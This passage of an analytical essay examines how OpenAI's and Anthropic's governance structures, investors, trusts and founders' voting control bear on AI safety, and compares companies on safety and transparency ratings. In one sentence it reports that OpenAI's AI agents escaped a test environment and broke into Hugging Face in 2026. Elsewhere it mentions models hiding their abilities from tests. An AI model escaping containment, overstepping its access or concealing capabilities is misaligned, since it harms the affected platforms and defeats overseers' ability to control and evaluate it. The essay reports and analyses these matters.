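Employees may have wanted to protect the coming sale of their shares, but many also admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. Investors' motives are easier to infer, since an employee walkout could have made their shares worthless.

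Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI that would have disqualified him as an independent director, and his power came from the people who would follow him. But he has invested in other companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, puts his stakes in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion. One is the chip maker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI. Brockman and D'Angelo also held shares in Cerebras.

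These stakes mean Altman could gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any of the company. They create a conflict of interest but don't show that OpenAI paid too much or took a safety risk to benefit anyone.

### What investors got in 2025

Investors used their leverage more openly when OpenAI next needed large sums. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank had a similar right to cut its investment, which could have shrunk a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion.

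In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap on returns and reduce the nonprofit to a shareholder without control. AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates signed a public letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Both had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still removed the cap.

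This is direct evidence that investors used their power, but they won a larger claim on profits rather than a say over safety. The attorneys general prevented the nonprofit from losing control, a change that would have mattered more for safety.

The final deal, announced on October 28, 2025, turned the company into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the company reached a certain value. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that include the following:

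- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and most of the company's directors must be independent of management.

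Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but only with two thirds of the votes that the Foundation doesn't hold. If each share carried one vote, Microsoft had 27/74, or about 36%, of those votes in October 2025, enough to block a removal by itself. The Foundation could also choose who fills any vacancy, so Fried and Reiter think the right to remove directors has little force.

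In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, which made OpenAI freer to use other suppliers. But OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a year-and-a-half investigation had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation or its committee neglects the mission. This matters because, while OpenAI remains unlisted, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over its duties as a public benefit corporation.

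### One group of people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano's appointment met a condition that the Foundation add, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board.

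*OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap between the two boards a conflict of interest, because the same people must serve a charitable mission and a company under pressure to increase its value. Fried and Reiter argue that the overlap puts the people responsible for the mission in direct charge of the company. The conflict should be smallest in decisions that everyone recognises as safety decisions, where directors have the same duty on both boards. It is larger in decisions about how much money to raise or how fast to grow, which can affect safety without counting as safety decisions.

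Gioino overstates Altman's control in writing that Altman selected the current board himself. The board still includes D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman. Christiano is also an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

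### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to reverse its change into a for-profit business. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

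The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The outcome left the 2025 structure in place but did not settle whether investors should have gained so much from a charity's work.

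It also removed an obstacle to a stock market listing. On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing but might wait to go public, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its latest valuation was $852 billion. Three weeks later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher price.

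Altman gave a different reason in September, when he ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). If safety is the real reason, OpenAI has made investors wait for the public's benefit, but the delay serves those investors if the reason is price, and both reasons could be true.

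If OpenAI went public, its new shareholders would not be able to elect directors either, but a falling share price would lower the value of employees' shares day by day rather than only at occasional sales. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 conditions. Outsiders could watch for such a request.

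### Can a board without investors do more harm?

Fried and Reiter call directors *guardians* if they choose their own successors and can override investors to serve a mission. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* agrees. Fried and Reiter reply that guardians may also do too much. Because nobody can dismiss them for a bad decision and they gain nothing from a good one, they may harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

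Their first example is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let a self-appointed board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing its Israeli partner's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever securities. A year later, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

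Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put everything investors owned at risk, apparently at least partly for safety. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and prominent researchers who had worried about safety later left too. Because the Foundation's directors still answer only to themselves and the attorneys general, Fried and Reiter think it could happen again. They consider Anthropic's arrangement less risky because a large majority of its shareholders can end its trust.

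The argument about investors is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had warned its investors about the danger they faced, and they didn't lose their money. By June 2026 the company was worth more than ten times its valuation in the share sale that followed the crisis.

It is also hard to know whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway as the company became more commercial. Jan Leike and John Schulman, two other senior researchers, moved to Anthropic in 2024, so their departures did not necessarily set back AI safety as a whole.

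The crisis also supports the usual criticism that guardians are too weak, since the board couldn't enforce its decision. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might have avoided it by keeping a successful chief executive whom they didn't trust. The result might also have been different if the board had explained its reasons to staff and found out beforehand what Microsoft would do.

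Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two examples of boards this well protected from investors, and that the one at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades. They also say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good or bad for society. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

### Did safety practice change after 2023?

Many of OpenAI's safety practices weakened after the failed dismissal, as we would expect if it shifted power towards people who wanted faster growth, but some became stricter.

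| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first safety framework, with danger thresholds for new models | Stricter |
| May 2024 | It closes Superalignment, a team working on how to control very capable AI | Looser |
| September 2024 | An independent board committee gains power to delay releases | Stricter |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | Looser |
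| April 2025 | A revised framework drops persuasion as a tracked danger and lets OpenAI relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them | Looser |
| October 2025 | The attorneys general make the committee's power to halt releases a condition of the restructuring | Stricter |
| 2026 | OpenAI closes its Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams | Looser |

*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dismantling four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them closed a year or more before it. Closing a team can also mean moving its members elsewhere, so the closures are weaker evidence than OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety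 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The time OpenAI allowed for safety testing fell sharply between 2023 and 2025. Outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In May 2024, staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, the Washington Post reported. By April 2025, some testers had only days with new models, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be partly true, but one person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

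The restructuring also changed the mission. OpenAI previously promised "safe" artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and now promises only that the technology will benefit everyone. Fried told Gioino that this mattered little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Their conditions are more specific than the word "safe" in the old mission.

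These changes are harder to connect with investors. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team within weeks of its October 2024 funding round, and it loosened its framework about two weeks after announcing the $40 billion round in March 2025. This timing fits the prediction that commitments weaken when a company needs money. But OpenAI raised money or let staff sell shares so often that almost any change would fall near one of these dates, and no published document shows an investor asking for less testing.

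Competition could have had the same effect without pressure from investors. Google, which doesn't depend on outside funding for its AI models, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Investors may still have intensified the competition by funding it.

The consequences of weak precautions became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team shortly before, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, though nobody has shown that the team would have prevented the attack. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

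The safety committee's record is mostly secret. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has ever used its power against the company's commercial interests.

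## Can Anthropic's trust and public-benefit charter restrain its founders and investors?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body responsible for Anthropic's mission, chooses most of the company's directors, whereas one nonprofit chooses all of OpenAI's. Anthropic's seven co-founders have most of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide.

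The founders gained those votes only when the company went public. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

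### Five classes of shares

The listing document of October 26, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
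| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all stock) and Google (13.4%) | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports Amazon's and Google's stakes from the final prospectus. Zinner gives the same split of votes and board seats as the October document, so amendments before the listing did not change either. An amendment in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

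Anthropic therefore has two controllers. The founders decide most shareholder votes, and the trust chooses most directors.

The founders together own about 10% of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4%, according to Lichtenberg. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, so their control gap is at least 40 percentage points. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would cut their joint stake to about 2% without reducing the Class F share's vote.

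A decision that cost Anthropic $1 billion, whether careful or reckless, would cost the seven founders a total of about $100 million now and $20 million after those gifts. Giving shares away also reduces what the founders would gain from rushing out a profitable model, though someone who plans to donate shares still has a reason to want a high share price.

### If the founders disagree

No founder controls the Class F share alone. If all seven vote, four must agree on how to use it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares. Suppose a fraction p of the Class A votes favours a proposal. The total in favour is then

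0.501p + 0.499p = p,

so the Class A holders decide. Public shareholders, who normally can't affect the result, would suddenly matter a great deal. So would the founders' own Class A shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have some extra weight, because he also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that they can't revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

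The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. If only three remain, two could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote. Once the share lapses, Class A holders would elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

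### If the trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. The listing document gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. They would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees ask the four directors they elected to dismiss him.
2. If those directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
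3. The four directors outvote the other three and appoint a new chief executive.

Amodei could remain a director, because the founders' stake lets them choose who fills the other three seats. But they couldn't restore him as chief executive through an ordinary shareholder vote, which elects only a minority of the board.

The plan could fail at the second step. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would fill only three of seven seats.

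An empty seat can leave the trust without a board majority. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). During those months, the trust had chosen at most three of six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would have left him in his job anyway.

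A board also needs the staff's support to dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, and at Anthropic the staff have a formal vote as well.

### If the founders and shareholders want to end the trust

Accounts of this rule conflict partly because the rule has changed.

An older version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required approval from both a special shareholder majority, called the Transfer Approval Threshold, and at least 75% of the board to change the trust's powers. On a board of five, that meant four directors. Once the trust had chosen three of the five directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree to a change.

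As of early October 2026, loops found, the charter had no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter change that would harm its special rights. loops concluded that any way of ending the trust without its consent must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

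Anthropic published that agreement with the listing document. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He doesn't say what majority each group would need, so it's unclear whether the old 75% applies to the new structure.

In a June headline for an article by Gioino, Fortune warned that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. That worry was reasonable when a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff are now the people to watch. Fried and Reiter argue that Anthropic's investors are better protected than OpenAI's because a large majority of them can end the trust, and that argument also needs revisiting.

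The employees' vote is therefore more important than it seems. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it beforehand as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so they would lose their votes in a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened.

Nobody knows how the staff would use those votes. Many own ordinary shares and would lose money if the trust slowed the company down. Some probably joined because they worry about AI, and might side with the trust against a founder who had stopped being careful. The trust is well placed to restrain outside investors, but would struggle to restrain founders whom the staff support.

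### What Delaware law requires

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

This duty leaves directors a lot of freedom. They meet it if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and make one that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board could meet it whether it released a risky model or cancelled it.

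Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. At OpenAI, they must own at least 2% of the shares to do so, while in a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, whereas 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. By comparison, SpaceX's shareholders need about $53 billion of shares to bring a derivative suit.

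A lower threshold doesn't necessarily favour safety, because an investor could equally sue the directors for giving too much weight to the public and too little to profit. People who own no shares can't sue under this duty even if a model harms them, though they may have other legal claims. The trust can't sue under it either, because its single share is far below 2% of the total and has no market price.

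Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and shareholders have brought very few cases about the balancing duty. Courts have not yet decided how much danger to the public a board may accept for profit. A shareholder who sued Anthropic over an unsafe release would be asking a judge to decide that with little precedent.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation isn't permanent. Under Delaware's default rule, a company can give it up if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve. At Anthropic, this would require a proposal from the board, where the trust chooses most directors, and the founders' votes. Each could block the other, unless the founders and employees had first overruled the trust.

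### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google can't vote in board elections with their Class N shares, but both companies supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Zinner found that five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

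Some of these terms give Anthropic a reason to hurry. Rijo found in the exhibits to the listing document that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delay for safety testing reduced sales, it could therefore also reduce funding. Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 30, an average of almost $18 billion a quarter, which is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

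The listing weakened this pressure for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sales, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz had counted before the listing. Google's purchase of $10 billion in shares counted towards the funding it had promised, so it had only $10 billion left to withhold. Anthropic can probably afford to delay a model over the next year without a supplier's help. That may not last, because the commitments run for many years and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing capacity.

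Zinner adds that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The case for amoral drift at Anthropic still rests mainly on the opportunity for it.

### Refusing the Pentagon and holding back Mythos

Anthropic's defenders can point to two costly decisions it made in 2026. In the first, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the armed forces and their contractors.

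The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

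This is good evidence that the company would accept a loss rather than drop a restriction, but it does not show that the restriction was in the public interest. People who fear automated killing or mass surveillance will think it was, while those who think elected governments should decide how to defend a country may prefer that no company has such a veto. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

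The second decision concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In April Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear gain in its ability to find them.

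About two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude, though that figure isn't limited to Mythos.

The restricted release probably cost Anthropic some sales, but it also brought publicity and goodwill from large customers. Anthropic delayed the product briefly rather than cancelling it, though one would still expect such a costly delay from a company willing to give up profit for safety.

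Founder voting control can't explain either decision, because the Class F share didn't exist yet. The decisions suggest that a company can resist a government or delay a product without giving its founders most of the votes.

The trust's role is harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's power to object doesn't show that the trustees did so, and in both cases the managers had chosen the cautious course themselves. A better test of the trust would be a case where the founders wanted to go ahead and the trust's directors stopped them.

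### A weaker promise to pause

The change to Anthropic's safety framework came closer to testing whether the trust and charter can restrain the company's founders and investors. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its rivals, Time reported. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on.

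The framework's rules had called for the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees should therefore have had a chance to object, and they either agreed or objected without success.

Kaplan's argument is serious because it raises the dilemma about careless rivals that Hart and Zingales left unsolved. A developer that stops also loses influence over regulators and access to the newest models for safety research.

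But competition was already fierce in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as pausing became expensive. It had also completed a $30 billion funding round earlier that month. The timing fits the prediction that staff, suppliers and investors weaken commitments around funding rounds, but competition explains it equally well. No published document shows an investor asking for the change.

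Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the listing document. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A trust that wanted to slow that work would be challenging the company's central strategy, which is much harder than delaying one model.

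### Are the trustees the right people?

The trustees appoint their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and lists AI safety first among the fields they should know. The four who were serving at the time of the listing came from elsewhere:

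- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. He joined in October, when Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under growing pressure.

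The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's first trustees but left in 2024.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The difference matters because the trustees would hear about problems from managers who know far more than they do. For example, the founders might say that a new model's tests are reassuring. A former central banker can check whether they followed the agreed procedure, but may struggle to tell whether the tests would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities, which Weiss would call a competence problem.

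Anthropic's defenders can answer that the trustees choose directors rather than test models, and that Bernanke and Shah have years of experience judging people. People with careers outside AI also have less reason to worry about offending the industry. Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed to the board in April, runs the drug company Novartis, which can't sell a medicine until it persuades regulators that the medicine is safe. These are fair points, but they would be more convincing if at least one trustee could challenge the founders on technical grounds.

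Anthropic argues more broadly that its structure lets it act for the public in ways ordinary shareholders might resist. It has put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. It also publishes an annual report on its progress, in which its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith.

The fund costs the other shareholders money, but giving money away doesn't make a model safer. In the report, Anthropic assesses itself by measures it chose. Mowshowitz thinks that in the listing document Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, new shareholders may feel misled when a costly delay comes, even though they can't outvote the people who order it.

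The trust writes the closing commentary in the annual report, so once a year it can disagree with the founders in public without removing a director. Outsiders will learn more from that commentary if the trustees ever use it to criticise a particular decision.

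## Do companies controlled by a founder score worse on safety ratings?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. The index rates many companies on the same questions, which allows a wider comparison than case studies of single companies. In the Summer 2026 edition, companies controlled by a founder scored lower on average than the rest. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it disappears when companies with a mission body are excluded.

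### How the index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They organised it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five companies answered.

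Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Form of control in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
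| Anthropic | 2.66 | Mission body (a trust) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Mission body (a nonprofit) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Two founders of the parent company, if they agree |
| Meta | 1.32 | One founder |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | Unclear |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | A partnership of senior managers nominates most of the parent's directors |
| xAI | 0.65 | One founder |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | One founder |
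| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | Unclear |

Anthropic's founders did not yet have the special share that Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, described in October.

No company scored well. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is a C+. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that several Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement in November calling Anthropic unsafe.

### What the scores show about control

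The four founder-controlled companies averaged 1.11, and the other five averaged 1.40. Four companies picked at random from the nine would have a combined ranking at least as poor as that of the founder-controlled companies 37% of the time.

That figure depends on whether founders control Z.ai and Mistral, which is unclear. If they control both, a result this poor would occur by chance only about 8% of the time.

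The result for mission bodies is more striking. The two companies that have one came first and second, which random labelling would produce with a probability of

2/9 × 1/8 = 1/36.

But country matters too. All three Chinese companies and the only European one scored below 0.9, and none of them is known to have a mission body. Among the five American companies, the two with mission bodies scored highest, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

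Among the American companies, the effect of a mission body also can't be separated from the effect of founder control, because the three without a mission body all have controlling founders. That would require a large American developer with neither, such as Microsoft, and the index doesn't cover one.

The scores also don't support the prediction that founder-controlled companies vary more than others. Founder-controlled companies scored between 0.47 and 2.01, while the rest scored between 0.33 and 2.66.

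### What the grades reward

Company structure is one of the 37 indicators. The reviewers received a description of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit, but the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek described each only as a for-profit company and didn't mention their founders' voting power. A reviewer could therefore score a company higher for having a trust or nonprofit, which would make the comparison partly circular.

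This probably made little difference to the ranking. Without the whole governance domain, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, so the order stays the same. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small either way.

Disclosure is a bigger problem because reviewers can't give credit for a test that a company ran but never mentioned. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself, by checking whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. xAI's silence may therefore have lowered its score.

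The current harms domain depends less on what companies choose to publish, because outsiders can run safety tests on a model and count reported incidents. Founder-controlled companies did somewhat worse there. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-, and xAI got an F, partly because of Grok's sexualised images. But if companies were labelled founder-controlled at random, the labelled group would still rank at least this poorly 22% of the time.

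Mistral complained to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises developers for releasing their models' weights, even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The three Chinese companies also release weights. Mistral's argument is reasonable for business customers but weaker for people who want to misuse a model, because they can remove the controls.

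Even a perfect measure of safety wouldn't show that mission bodies make companies safer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, and then created the trust. They would probably have published more safety research under an ordinary structure too. Money may also matter, since a small company can't afford as many safety staff as Google. But xAI's parent could easily have paid for a larger team.

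### Another rating with a different order

Stanford University's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing and use. It covers eight of the nine companies in the safety index.

| Company | Transparency score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
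| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

Anthropic again came first among these companies and xAI again did badly, but Google beat OpenAI. DeepSeek, which failed on safety, scored about the same as Meta. The two companies with mission bodies averaged 40.5, compared with 29.5 for the four controlled by founders.

The Stanford researchers also scored two large listed companies that have neither a controlling founder nor a mission body. IBM got 95, the highest score of all, and Amazon got 39. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open without a mission body. But it is weak evidence of how a leading AI developer would behave, because IBM sells mostly smaller models to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

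Both ratings reward disclosure, so they don't independently confirm each other. A company could score well for transparency by publishing a detailed account of a dangerous model.

### Ties between the raters and the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page says that the institute refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and SpaceXAI as examples. It has other ties to the people behind the companies it rates:

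- Elon Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme. *Future of Life Institute*, an archived Wikipedia article, puts his initial donation at $10 million.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been a director of the institute since its founding and has donated to it. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, which made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), and an early backer of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2020).
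- Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the institute $1.9 million, according to a profile on the EA Forum. One of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board, as Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes the *New York Times*. Another, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and later joined Anthropic.

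These ties could favour Anthropic, where Tallinn and Moskovitz had money at stake, but several facts count against that. Outside reviewers set the grades, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Stanford's researchers also put Anthropic ahead of the other companies that both ratings cover. xAI didn't get a good grade despite Musk's early donation.

Tallinn has also taken positions that would hurt his investment. In 2023 he told Semafor that he had invested in AI companies to displace money from investors who didn't care about safety, and that this plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*). *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to AI training in December 2026.

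A company's rating may depend more on whether its founders share the reviewers' outlook than on money. Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the six domains is entirely about such risks. Companies whose founders share these concerns are likely to score better, and those founders are also the ones who set up mission bodies. A reader who cares more about wrongful censorship or access to cheap models would weigh the evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

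### Large changes under the same controllers

The previous edition, from Winter 2025, allows a comparison of each company with its own past.

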